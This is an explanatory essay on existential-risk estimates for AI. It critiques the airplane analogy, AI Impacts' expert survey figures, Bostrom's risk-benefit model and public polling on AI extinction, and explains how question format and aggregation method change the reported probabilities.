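The figure comes from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). AI Impacts, a research group, contacted about 4,271 people who had published at either of two big machine learning conferences, and 738 responded. In one randomly chosen group, 149 respondents gave the probability of future AI advances causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and their median answer was 5%. In another, 162 gave the probability of this happening because humans could not control AI. Their median was 10%, and the 81 who answered 10% or more are the "half" in the airplane argument.

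The answers are inconsistent, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route should be less likely than extinction from AI overall. AI Impacts suggests that the inconsistency could be due to chance, since different people answered the two questions, or to people finding a more specific scenario more likely.

Harari and colleagues wrote that half of "over 700 top academics and researchers" had given at least 10%. They didn't mention that only 162 people had answered that question, or that some respondents were students. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of alarm about technology, called the claim false in the Techdirt article *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*. She quoted the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who had noted that only "81 people estimated the probability as 10% or higher". Weiss-Blatt added that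 there are hundreds of thousands of AI researchers.

The small sample is not a serious problem in itself. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that each question goes to a random selection of respondents, so, as in an opinion poll, their answers fairly represent everyone who took part. With 162 people, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points, so if all 738 had answered the question, between 42% and 58% of them would probably have said 10% or more.

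The views of the 83% who never responded are harder to know. People who worry about AI might be keener to take such a survey. Grace's reply mostly concerns the 2023 survey, which used similar methods. The invitation didn't mention risk, and about 95% of people who answered any question reached the end. Those who had thought little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median as everyone else. This makes a large bias unlikely, though other kinds of people may be missing. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, said she had ignored her invitation because she doesn't usually answer such emails from strangers. She suspects that junior researchers, who get less email, are more likely to take part.

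Harris and Raskin could have used a more defensible figure from the same survey. AI Impacts also asked what would happen in the long run if machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and it didn't limit this question to the two small groups. Of those who answered, 48% gave at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, with human extinction as the example. Holt's introduction on NBC came close to this wording. But 25% of respondents put the chance at zero, so in the airplane comparison, a quarter of the engineers would see no risk of a crash.

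The argument still holds after these corrections. People wouldn't board a plane if half the engineers gave a crash a 5% chance or more, and because flying is normally so safe, even a far lower figure would keep them away. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, calculated that from 2018 to 2022 airline passengers worldwide had about a 1 in 13.7 million chance of being killed each time they boarded. If the engineers' 10% were a thousand times too high, the true chance would be 1 in 10,000, and the flight would still be more than 1,000 times as dangerous as an ordinary one.

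### What engineers know about planes

The mathematician Giansiracusa called the comparison "wildly misleading" in a thread about the New York Times essay. He wrote that engineers base their estimates of flight safety on well-understood physics and a lot of data, while estimates of an AI apocalypse are "just made-up numbers". He also thinks AI experts are biased because they benefit when people believe AI is more powerful than it is, whereas airlines gain nothing by telling passengers that flying is risky.

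Giansiracusa is right that a 10% estimate from an aircraft engineer would be much stronger evidence than one from an AI researcher. The engineer might have found a crack in the wing and calculated how fast it would grow, while the AI researcher has done nothing comparable.

But ignorance of a plane's risks is a poor reason to board it. Suppose the engineers said that they had never built anything like this plane, didn't fully understand how it flew, and could only guess at its chance of crashing. Most passengers would refuse to board, and no regulator would let it take off. Aviation authorities require the manufacturer to show that any failure likely to destroy an airliner is extremely improbable, which they usually take to mean about once in a billion flight hours. A manufacturer couldn't satisfy this rule by arguing that nobody knew the odds.

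The airplane comparison works only if listeners accept that AI could kill all humans. That is one of the points experts disagree about, whereas everyone knows that planes can crash and kill the people on board. A listener who doubts that AI could cause extinction will find the comparison irrelevant, so the speaker has to explain first how it could happen.

### Staying at the gate

"Would you board?" is the wrong question to ask about superintelligence because it implies that people can opt out of the risk. A nervous passenger can go home, but someone who stops using chatbots will still die if other people build a superintelligence that kills everyone. A closer parallel would be an airline that planned to put the whole population on its plane without asking.

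This makes the danger harder to justify, since people generally object more to risks imposed on them than to risks they choose. It also makes the danger harder to avoid. If one company stops building AI but its rivals continue, everyone is still on the plane, and the company's managers may argue that passengers are better off with a careful pilot. Harari and colleagues consider a similar worry, that the West would lose to China if it slowed down. They reply that releasing uncontrolled AI into society could itself make the West lose. That may be true, but it doesn't explain how to get every country to stop.

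In September 2026 Axios offered a version that fits Hubinger's warning better, because it also concerns future systems. It asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing still didn't know how to make it safe. A passenger who heard this could reasonably stay in her seat and then demand that Boeing not build the new plane until it knew how to make it safe. Axios also pointed out that people inside an AI company may use a 10% p(doom) as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while people outside hear it as a safety alarm.

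### What the flight is for

Some operations are worth a 10% chance of death, though hardly any trip is. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) compares building superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal". The condition is ordinary mortality. About 170,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases and aging that a superintelligence might learn to cure.

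The philosopher Nick Bostrom begins with a simple model in which people have an average of 40 years left to live, but would have 1,400 if superintelligence went well. If p is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone immediately, building it gives people an average of (1 − p) × 1,400 years. That is more than 40 years as long as p is below about 97% (1 − 40/1,400).

Few people would accept a 97% chance of extinction on these terms. Under the model, it would be equally acceptable to launch a superintelligence that was certain to kill 97% of humanity and give everyone else 1,400 years, because the average is the same. Most people would call that mass murder. In a note to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom asks readers not to fixate on the specific numbers and says that a full answer would have to include important factors he leaves out. His calculation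 counts only people alive now.

A patient can also postpone surgery while surgeons improve. Suppose a woman has a 1% chance of dying in each year before superintelligence arrives, and catastrophe has a 10% chance if companies build it today. If she would live Bostrom's 1,400 years should catastrophe be avoided, she would gain from a ten-year delay only if it cut the chance of catastrophe to about 1%. If the chance today were 20%, cutting it to 10% would be enough. So even people who care only about their own lifespan should want to know how much safer a delay would make AI, and the airplane and surgery comparisons don't include that information.

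Harari and colleagues mention that AI could help defeat cancer and solve the climate crisis, but answer that the height of "the skyscraper of benefits" doesn't matter "if the foundation collapses". Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Dilemma* (2023), the page for Harris and Raskin's talk, makes the same point about utopia and dystopia. This argument would be decisive if collapse were certain. If the probability is 10%, nine out of ten possible futures avoid collapse, and the benefits in those futures must be counted too. The statistician Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, criticizes Bostrom's conclusion but agrees that one should consider both the pros and the cons. Economists have tried to weigh them for society as a whole. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) investigates how high a probability of extinction a benevolent planner would tolerate in return for faster economic growth.

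### A stronger version of the argument

The airplane argument doesn't need the survey figure or the passenger's choice. A speaker could put it this way:

"A company is building a new kind of plane and plans to put all of us on it. Many of its own engineers think there is a serious chance it will crash. They disagree about how high the chance is, and none of them can show that the plane is safe. It might do a lot of good, but it shouldn't take off until independent inspectors have good evidence it will stay in the air."

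This version relies on the experts' numbers only to show that many informed people take the danger seriously. Grace defends her survey similarly, saying that researchers' guesses are not reliable forecasts, but that they disprove the common claim that nobody who works in AI is worried and justify a serious investigation. The stronger version also matches another comparison in the New York Times essay, to drug companies, which must test new medicines before selling them.

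Critics can still object that no one knows what test a superintelligence should have to pass, or who could enforce it in every country. Bostrom would add that people will die during the wait. But these are objections to a policy that someone has proposed, whereas "Would you board?" is only a yes-or-no question.

### Russian roulette and football

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has accused AI companies of playing Russian roulette with everyone on Earth. One bullet in six chambers gives about a 17% chance of death, which is within Hinton's range of 10–20%. It also matches an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord, who in his 2020 book *The Precipice* put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six, with AI contributing one in ten. (*The Economics of p(doom)* reports this as the chance of human extinction by 2100, which is a narrower outcome and a shorter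 period than Ord gave.)

Russian roulette has no prize for surviving, so the comparison leaves out the benefits of AI even more completely than the plane comparison does. Russian roulette also has exact odds. The comparison works best for a speaker who thinks the companies are risking other people's lives for very little. Anyone who hopes AI will cure cancer will reject it.

Some comparisons only help people judge the size of a number. Before the 2016 American presidential election, the New York Times gave Hillary Clinton an 85% chance of winning and told readers that she was about as likely to lose as a professional football kicker is to miss a 37-yard field goal. Fans had seen many such kicks miss, so they had some sense of how likely 15% is. Clinton lost, and the comparison should have made that a little less surprising.

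A speaker could explain a 10% p(doom) in the same way, by comparing it to a football team's one-in-ten chance of reaching the playoffs. Fans know that such teams usually miss the playoffs but occasionally make them. The comparison doesn't address whether a 10% chance of extinction is acceptable, and some listeners will find it flippant. It could also mislead them about where the number came from, since analysts can check playoff odds, but not p(doom), against many past seasons.

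### Testing the rules for comparisons

The best-known rules for comparing risks come from a manual for managers of chemical plants, which Vincent Covello, Peter Sandman and Paul Slovic wrote in 1988. They sorted comparisons into five ranks according to how acceptable they thought the plant's neighbors would find them. These are some of the types in each rank, with examples for AI added:

| Rank | Type of comparison | Example for AI |
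|---|---|---|
| 1 (most acceptable) | The same risk at another time, or someone else's estimate of it | "I said 5% two years ago, and now I say 10%" |
| 2 | Doing something and not doing it | "10% if companies race, 4% if they slow down" |
| 3 | One cause of a harm and all its causes together | "AI makes up over half of the total risk of extinction" |
| 4 | Another specific cause of the same harm | "AI is more likely than an asteroid to wipe us out" |
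| 5 (rarely acceptable) | An unrelated risk | "Would you board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing?" |

The airplane argument is in the lowest rank, but Covello and his co-authors were thinking of managers who reassure people by saying a factory is less dangerous than smoking or driving. Neighbors may resent this because they choose to drive but didn't choose the factory. Harris and Raskin used an unrelated risk to alarm people, so they are unlikely to cause that kind of resentment.

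The ranking was based on experience and judgement, and it failed its first test. In 1990 Emilie Roth and colleagues showed four groups the manual's 14 examples, all about a chemical plant, and asked how acceptable each one was. Their answers did not correlate with the manual's ranking. The participants didn't live near the plant and had no reason to distrust its manager, so real neighbors might have agreed with the manual more. Still, comparing unrelated risks is not enough reason to reject the airplane argument. Roth's result isn't a reason to use it either, since people can find a comparison acceptable and still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

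### When a tiny chance outweighs everything

Some people argue that AI deserves attention even if extinction is very unlikely, because so much is at stake. They use expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose a safety program would lower the chance of extinction by one in a million. With 8.3 billion people alive, that saves 8,300 lives on average, so by this measure it ranks above a health program that is certain to save 1,000.

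The result is far more extreme if future generations count. In a 2013 paper, Bostrom estimated that at least 10¹⁶ people (ten thousand trillion) could still live on Earth if humanity survives. Lowering the chance of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point, or 1 in 100 million, would be worth 100 million lives (10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸), which would make it more valuable than ending malaria.

Bostrom's two papers show that the acceptable risk of extinction depends heavily on whether future people count. His 2026 calculation leaves them out and can justify a high risk for the sake of those alive now. If future people count fully, almost any delay that makes their existence slightly more likely is worthwhile.

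Many people suspect a trick in the argument from tiny probabilities, even if they can't find a mistake in the arithmetic. Yudkowsky named the problem "Pascal's mugging" in 2007, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of heaven makes it rational to believe in God. A stranger demands five dollars and says that otherwise he will use magic powers to kill a trillion people. You think he is almost certainly lying, but if you give him even a one-in-a-billion chance of telling the truth, refusing leads to 1,000 deaths on average, so you should pay. If you think the chance is smaller, he can always threaten more people, even though you have learned nothing new about his powers.

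Very small probabilities cause the same problem in the argument about AI. Nobody can tell whether a safety program lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 100 million or 1 in 100 billion, but the program is a thousand times more valuable in the first case. It might also raise the chance slightly, perhaps by helping a reckless company overtake a careful one, and then the same enormous number of future lives would count against it. The expected value therefore depends almost entirely on a guess that no one has good grounds for.

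A 10% chance of catastrophe is far larger than the tiny probabilities in a Pascal's mugging. If the catastrophe would kill all 8.3 billion people alive, a 10% chance of it means 830 million deaths on average, without counting future people. Even 1% is well within the range people deal with in ordinary life, and many homeowners insure against fires that are less likely. The airplane argument therefore isn't a Pascal's mugging, since a passenger who stays at the gate is responding to a substantial chance of death and doesn't need trillions of lives at stake to justify it.

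### How people react to the stakes

Expected value also requires people to respond in proportion to probabilities, which they rarely did in the insurance experiments. In 1999 the economists James Hammitt and John Graham found the same problem with health risks. They reviewed surveys that asked people what they would pay to reduce these risks, and ran some of their own. The amounts usually rose much less than in proportion to the reduction in risk, and sometimes hardly at all.

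Most people also leave out future generations, which supply nearly all the value in Bostrom's 2013 calculation. Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber studied this in 2019 with about 2,500 people in Britain and the United States. Participants compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Nearly all agreed that extinction was the worst, but only about 23% of one group thought the difference between the second and third outcomes was greater than the difference between the first and second. People seemed to be thinking mainly of the deaths themselves.

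Answers changed when participants read that, without extinction, humanity would go on to a very long future that was better than today in every way. About 77% of that group said the bigger gap was between 80% of people dying and everyone dying. This suggests that people can care about future generations but usually need a reminder, and that the quality of the future matters to them. Someone who expects the future to be miserable has less reason to be moved by the prospect of 10¹⁶ future lives.

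Many of the people who warn most loudly about AI don't use the small-chance argument. Yudkowsky rejects it and thinks catastrophe is very likely if anyone builds superintelligence with current methods. Hubinger, whose estimate is "more than 10%", doesn't need it either. A speaker who says that "even a tiny chance" would justify action may make listeners think she believes the chance is tiny, and remind them of the mugger.

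The argument would also have little effect on listeners who are already more worried than most researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (2026) reports that, before the event, the audience's median estimate for extinction or severe disempowerment was in the 40–60% range. If Harris and Raskin had told that audience about engineers who gave a 10% chance of a crash, many would have heard a lower number than their own. Most of the public may be much less worried, though, because these people had chosen to attend and were told to assume that AI development continued unimpeded.

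## What the public says when asked for a probability

In the three weeks after Hubinger's post, pollsters asked Americans about the dangers of AI at least five times, but none of the results shows what probability the typical American gives to an AI catastrophe. When researchers asked a group of Americans for a probability in two different ways, the answers differed by a factor of about a million.

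### The polls of September 2026

Public First polled 2,064 adults for Politico within a week of the posts. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI would destroy humanity, and another 46% saw a significant or moderate risk. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) measured concern instead. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) and a Reuters/Ipsos poll described in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* asked about less extreme harms.

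| Poll | Date (2026) | Sample | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First | September 13–15 | 2,064 adults | Risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 17% "almost certain", 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| CBS News/YouGov | September 16–18 | 2,051 adults | AI models acting on their own to harm people | Most people worry about it |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Four days to September 20 | 1,277 adults | Whether AI companies have done enough to prevent serious harm to society | 73% worry that they haven't |
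| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released September 30 | Adults nationwide | Concern that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat |

Quinnipiac's two groups add up to 73%, the same as in the Reuters/Ipsos poll, but the polls measured different things. Someone who thinks AI could never wipe out humanity may still worry that companies are careless about fraud or hacking. The CBS question also covers much more than extinction, since an AI model that harmed one person would count.

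People may also differ on who or what they think would cause the harm. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting by themselves. Human misuse also ranked first in the CBS poll. So a poll about "AI risk" partly measures fear of other people, whereas Hubinger and Coxon were mainly warning about AI that nobody controls.

### Concern, risk and likelihood

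Likelihood is how probable an event is. In ordinary speech, risk also depends on how bad the event would be, so even a 2% chance of death can count as "significant". Concern is a feeling that also depends on things like how soon the event might happen and whether anyone can do something about it.

Polls about concern and polls about likelihood can give opposite impressions of who is more worried about AI. A woman who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 1% might be very concerned because she thinks of her children, while a man who thinks AI will probably end humanity in 500 years might not be concerned at all.

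The best-known question on the subject is ambiguous. In YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), the question ends "will cause the end of the human race on Earth?" Some people will answer according to how likely they think this is. Others will answer according to how bad it would be, and for them "very concerned" is the only sensible answer. In April 2023, 19% of 20,810 American adults said they were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. Yet in another American survey that year, an estimated 72% worried little or not at all about AI, and only 9% thought extinction from it even moderately likely within ten years. For extinction within fifty years the figure was 22%, which is relevant because YouGov's question has no time limit.

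Quinnipiac asked about a threat that future systems "could potentially" pose. This wording makes it even easier to express concern, because it covers any probability above zero.

The answer choices in Politico's question are closer to likelihoods, but they still don't translate into percentages. Hubinger's "more than 10%" could fit "moderate" or "significant". Someone who puts the chance at 60% has no good option, because the next choice above "significant" is "almost certain".

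People's concern about AI may not be specific to AI. In June 2025, YouGov found that 43% were concerned about AI ending the human race. When another YouGov survey asked about "a technology" doing so, 41% were concerned. That figure should be at least as high as the one for AI, because AI is a technology. The difference is small and the surveys took place at different times, but the similarity suggests that many people were expressing a general unease about where technology is heading. YouGov also found in April 2023 that at least four other possible causes of extinction concerned more people than AI did.

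### Agreeing that extinction is "likely"

Asking whether extinction is likely avoids some of these problems, but the results still vary a lot. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, found that 47.9% of American adults in a nationally representative 2023 survey agreed that AI was likely to cause human extinction. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported that 27% of 3,008 registered voters polled for the magazine The Argument said extinction from AI was likely.

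Americans had probably not become calmer in between. Part of the gap may come from agreement bias, people's tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says, especially when they have no firm opinion on the subject. The sociologists Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser demonstrated this in the 1970s with a question about crime. About 60% of one group agreed that individuals were more to blame for crime than social conditions, while about 57% of a comparable group agreed that social conditions were more to blame than individuals. Because the statements contradict each other, some people in each group must have agreed because agreeing was easy.

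If the 2023 survey had asked a second group whether AI was unlikely to cause extinction, many of them might have agreed too. Pollsters can reduce this agreement bias by asking "How likely or unlikely is it?" instead of presenting a statement. Also, one poll sampled adults and the other registered voters, so the bias may not explain the whole gap.

Jain also found that people who call extinction likely rarely treat it as an important political issue. Only 6% of voters listed AI among their top two issues, and 25% thought extinction likely but did not list AI. That means only about 2% both thought extinction likely and listed AI. The other 4% who listed it presumably cared about something else, such as jobs.

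Some of the 27% probably don't believe what they said, or have never thought about it before. But others could sincerely expect AI to end humanity in the distant future, or think politicians can't prevent it, and still care more about rent and health care at the next election.

### A percentage or "1 in X"

Alongside its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 American college graduates for the probability of human extinction by 2100. Their median answer was 5% from any cause and 2% from AI. Both figures were higher than those of superforecasters (1% and 0.38%) and slightly lower than those of experts (6% and 3%).

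The Forecasting Research Institute then questioned people from the same sample again. This time it first showed them examples of low-probability events and asked for the chance of extinction as "1 in X". Their estimates were roughly a million times lower. A drop that large would turn an estimate of 5% into 1 in 20 million.

People hadn't learned anything about AI or nuclear war that could justify such a change. Most of them probably had no number in mind before the survey, only a sense that extinction was very unlikely, and they looked for an answer that expressed it. On a percentage scale, 1% or 2% is close to the bottom, so it seems to mean "very unlikely". In a "1 in X" format, a million or a billion comes to mind just as easily as a hundred.

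The institute changed two things at once, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from the format and how much from the examples. Examples of rare events give people a useful sense of scale, but they can also anchor estimates, pulling them towards the example's value. Someone who has just read about a 1 in 300,000 risk may look for a number near it, or decide that extinction must be much rarer. Showing people a 1 in 6 chance of losing at Russian roulette instead might have led to much higher estimates.

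The result undermines the ranking of the public, experts and superforecasters. If the change of format affected only the public, the public would appear far less worried than the superforecasters. The result doesn't show that the true public estimate is 1 in 20 million, because both formats push people towards certain numbers, but the percentages are probably too high for anyone who meant "almost impossible".

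In an online discussion of the result, one commenter argued that the format would matter less for experts, who had mostly thought about the subject already, and for superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. Another agreed but said that even a smaller effect could be enormous. If the "1 in X" format lowered superforecasters' estimates by three orders of magnitude instead of six, their 0.38% estimate for AI would become about 1 in 260,000.

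### Rounding and "fifty-fifty"

People usually round the percentages they write, often to a multiple of 5 or 10. Rounding hardly matters when the answer is around 40%, but it can greatly distort an average when the probability is tiny. Suppose 100 people all believe the chance of extinction is 1 in 10,000, or 0.01%. If 80 of them write 0% and 20 write 1%, the average is 0.2%, which is 20 times what they all believe.

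The answer "50%" causes a different problem, because people also use it to say that they have no idea. Surveys tend to produce too many answers of exactly 50%. In their 1999 paper *Fifty-Fifty = 50%?*, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin argued that many of these come from the everyday phrase "fifty-fifty", which may only mean "It could happen or it could not, who knows?" A person who means this may write 50 when a survey asks for a number. People do this less when they see a scale from 0% to 100% than when they fill in a blank.

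Whether people say 50% because they believe it or because they don't know matters greatly for extinction. Someone who believes humanity has a 50% chance of dying out should be terrified, whereas someone with no idea may never have thought about it. Suppose 80 out of 100 people say 2%, and the other 20 say 50% because they don't know. The mean is 11.6%, so a newspaper could report that the public puts the risk above one in ten, although nobody holds that view. The median is still 2%, which is one reason to prefer it here. Pollsters can also offer "I don't know" as an answer, or ask people who say 50% whether they mean equal chances or are just unsure.

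### Tick-box ranges

Many surveys list ranges for people to tick instead of giving them a blank to fill in. This is quicker, but people take hints from the list. In the 1980s the psychologist Norbert Schwarz and his colleagues asked Germans how much television they watched each day. 16% reported watching more than two and a half hours when most of the options were below that figure, and 38% did when most were above it. People seem to have assumed that the middle of the list was typical and placed themselves in relation to it.

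Television viewers can at least consult their memories, but a person who has never thought about the probability of extinction has little to go on besides the list of answer options. If the list has fourteen options below 10% and two above 90%, low answers will seem normal, whereas an answer of 1% will seem extreme on a list evenly spaced from 0% to 100%.

### The Harvard event

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, used ranges of this kind to test whether a talk changes people's estimates. In March 2026, Soares spoke at Harvard University for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then discussed it with him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including that language models may understand human values better because they learn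 from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

About 180 people attended the event, and 89 of them completed the same anonymous survey before and after it. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment if AI companies could carry on largely unimpeded. They chose one of seven ranges, from "under 5%" to "above 95%".

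| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Range containing the median answer | 40–60% | 60–80% |
| Mean, counting each answer as the middle of its range | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| Chose 40% or higher | 57% | 65% |
| Very or completely confident in their answer | 17% | 28% |
| Agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority | 93% | 96% |

The study's summary gives the median as 50% before the event and 70% afterwards. People chose from ranges, and these figures are the midpoints. The 20-point jump makes the change look bigger than it was. Of the 89 people, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 moved up and six moved down. The median moves by a whole range when the middle person's answer does, so the mean, which rose by about 6 points, gives a better idea of the effect.

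The high estimates before the event are harder to interpret. The audience had come to hear about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and was not typical even of Harvard. Of those attending, 93% agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with only about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024. The 40–60% range was also in the middle of the list and labeled "roughly a coin flip", so it was the natural choice for anyone with no idea. AI researchers who wrote their own numbers in answer to a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%, on the border between the two lowest ranges at Harvard. They were asked more than two years earlier and weren't told to assume that companies would be unimpeded, so the format is only one of several possible reasons for the gap.

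The talk affected newcomers most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the arguments, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. Before the event, there was no clear link between how much people knew and how worried they were.

Newcomers may have changed their answers because the arguments were new to them. They may also have felt more pressure to agree with a speaker they had just heard, although the survey was anonymous. The study had no comparison group, such as people who heard a talk by a skeptic, and no later survey to show whether the change lasted. Soares was both the speaker and an author of the study. The study is good evidence that people's answers changed that evening, but not that their beliefs changed.

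### Which comparisons hold up

An estimate that depends so much on the question can still show change over time if the question stays the same. If YouGov's wording adds ten percentage points to the share of people who say they are concerned, it should do so every year, and the change between years will still be about right. YouGov repeated its question in November 2023, and YouGov (2025) gives two later results. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports another from the end of 2024, apparently for the same question.

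| Date | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |

Concern fell after the first wave of publicity about AI and then recovered. The 9-point drop from April 2023 to March 2025 is too large to be due to chance. The 6-point rise over the next three months is less certain, because the June sample of 1,112 people had a margin of error of about 4 points. If the March sample was of similar size, chance alone could produce a difference of almost 6 points. Earlier questions can also affect later answers, and the April 2023 question came at the end of a three-question poll, while the June 2025 question was part of a longer survey about AI.

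The totals can also hide large changes within groups. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern among liberals rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while concern among conservatives went from 45% to 44%. A different reading of the word "concerned" can't easily explain this, since both groups answered the same question.

How far apart the political camps appear depends on the question. In Politico's poll, 17% of both Donald Trump's and Kamala Harris's 2024 voters thought it almost certain that AI would destroy humanity, according to The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026). Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* concluded from that poll that the parties differed little. In the same week, a poll in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are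 rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious. Those risks include lost jobs and false information, so Democrats may be more worried about AI in general without being more inclined to expect extinction.

Questions about policy are easier to answer than questions about probability, but their results also depend on the options offered. When Politico asked people to choose between pausing development and continuing it, 48% chose the pause and 31% chose to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. Apparently, many people who would choose a pause over full speed prefer a slowdown to both.

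These polls all found a majority for caution, though its size varied. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% thought slowing down would be good and 13% thought it would be bad. In Quinnipiac's, 86% supported independent safety standards even if these slowed development. Four pollsters, including CBS, found more support for slowing AI than for letting it continue at full speed, even though they worded their questions differently, so a politician can rely on that finding more safely than on any single percentage.

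## Reporting expert surveys whose answers are widely spread

Experts disagree about AI catastrophe so much that a reporter can summarize one set of answers in several accurate ways that sound nothing alike. Suppose ten experts give these probabilities: 0%, 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 90%. Every headline in this table is true:

| Headline | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Typical expert puts the risk at 5% | The median, since the fifth and sixth answers are both 5% |
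| Experts put the risk at 18% on average | The mean, 183.1 divided by 10 |
| Four in ten experts see at least a 10% risk | The answers 10%, 20%, 50% and 90% |
| One expert in five sees at least an even chance | The answers 50% and 90% |
| Most experts say 5% or more | Six of the ten answers |
| Most experts say 5% or less | Six of the ten answers |

The last two can both be true because the two people who said exactly 5% count towards each.

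### Choosing a summary

The median best represents what a typical expert thinks, but it doesn't show whether the experts above it are slightly or extremely worried.

The mean suits a reader who thinks one of the ten experts is right but has no idea which. If she gives each expert an equal chance of being right, her probability of catastrophe is the mean of their answers, 18.3%. About half of that comes from the expert who said 90%, and the mean of the other nine answers is 10.3%. A reporter who gives the mean should also mention that a few high answers pull it up.

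The share of experts whose estimates are above some threshold shows whether only a small minority is worried. But the reporter chooses the threshold, and small changes in its wording matter because people tend to answer in round numbers. Four of the ten experts gave estimates of at least 10%, but only three gave estimates of more than 10%.

Forecasters sometimes combine estimates by pooling the odds. The odds of an event are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 50% means odds of 1, and a probability of 1% means odds of 1/99. To pool n estimates, they multiply the odds together, take the nth root, and turn the result back into a probability:

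pooled odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

If one expert says 1% and another says 50%, the mean of their answers is 25.5%. The pooled odds, calculated as a geometric mean, are √(1/99 × 1), or about 0.10, which is a probability of about 9%. Pooling by odds gives a lower result because cutting an answer from 1% to 0.1% changes the pooled odds by about as large a factor as raising it from 1% to 10%, but hardly changes the mean.

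The main attraction of this method is that new evidence has the same effect whether the experts account for it before or after pooling their estimates. If they learn something that should triple everyone's odds, the pooled odds triple either way. The mean doesn't have this property. But pooling by odds makes sense only if the experts chose their low numbers carefully, which many survey respondents don't do.

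### Zeros and round numbers

A single answer of 0% makes the pooled odds zero, even if everyone else says 90%, so anyone pooling the ten answers has to drop or replace the 0%. Dropping it gives 7.5%, replacing it with 0.1% gives 4.9%, and replacing it with one in a million gives 2.5%. Either replacement leaves the median at 5% and the mean at 18.3%.

Real surveys contain many answers of 0%. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reanalyzed the answers of 1,321 AI researchers from AI Impacts' 2023 survey and found that the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%. So about one researcher in twenty must have answered 0% or very close to it. Katja Grace writes in AI Impacts' FAQ that many answers of 0% and 1% may really stand for tiny fractions of a percent. As she notes, the difference doesn't affect the median and barely affects the mean,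 but it could greatly change the pooled odds.

When experts answer in round numbers, the median can jump from one popular answer to the next. If the two experts who said 5% had said 10%, the median of the ten answers would double from 5% to 10%, while the mean would rise only from 18.3% to 19.3%. Something similar happened between AI Impacts' third and fourth surveys.

### The 2023 survey

The third survey took place in the fall of 2023, and 2,778 people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals took part. Each person who reached the extinction question got one of three versions, chosen at random. These are the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*:

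| Cause of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

As in 2022, researchers gave a higher probability when the question mentioned loss of control. The difference is less likely to be due to chance this time, because with samples this large, chance alone would produce such a gap between the means in fewer than one in a hundred surveys.

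Participants also divided 100% among possible long-run effects, from extremely good to extremely bad, of machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median for "extremely bad" was again 5%, but the mean was only 9%. The mean should have been at least as high as 16.2%, since this question covered more outcomes and assumed that the machines would exist. Perhaps people hesitate to write 70% beside one outcome when all the others have to fit into the remaining 30%.

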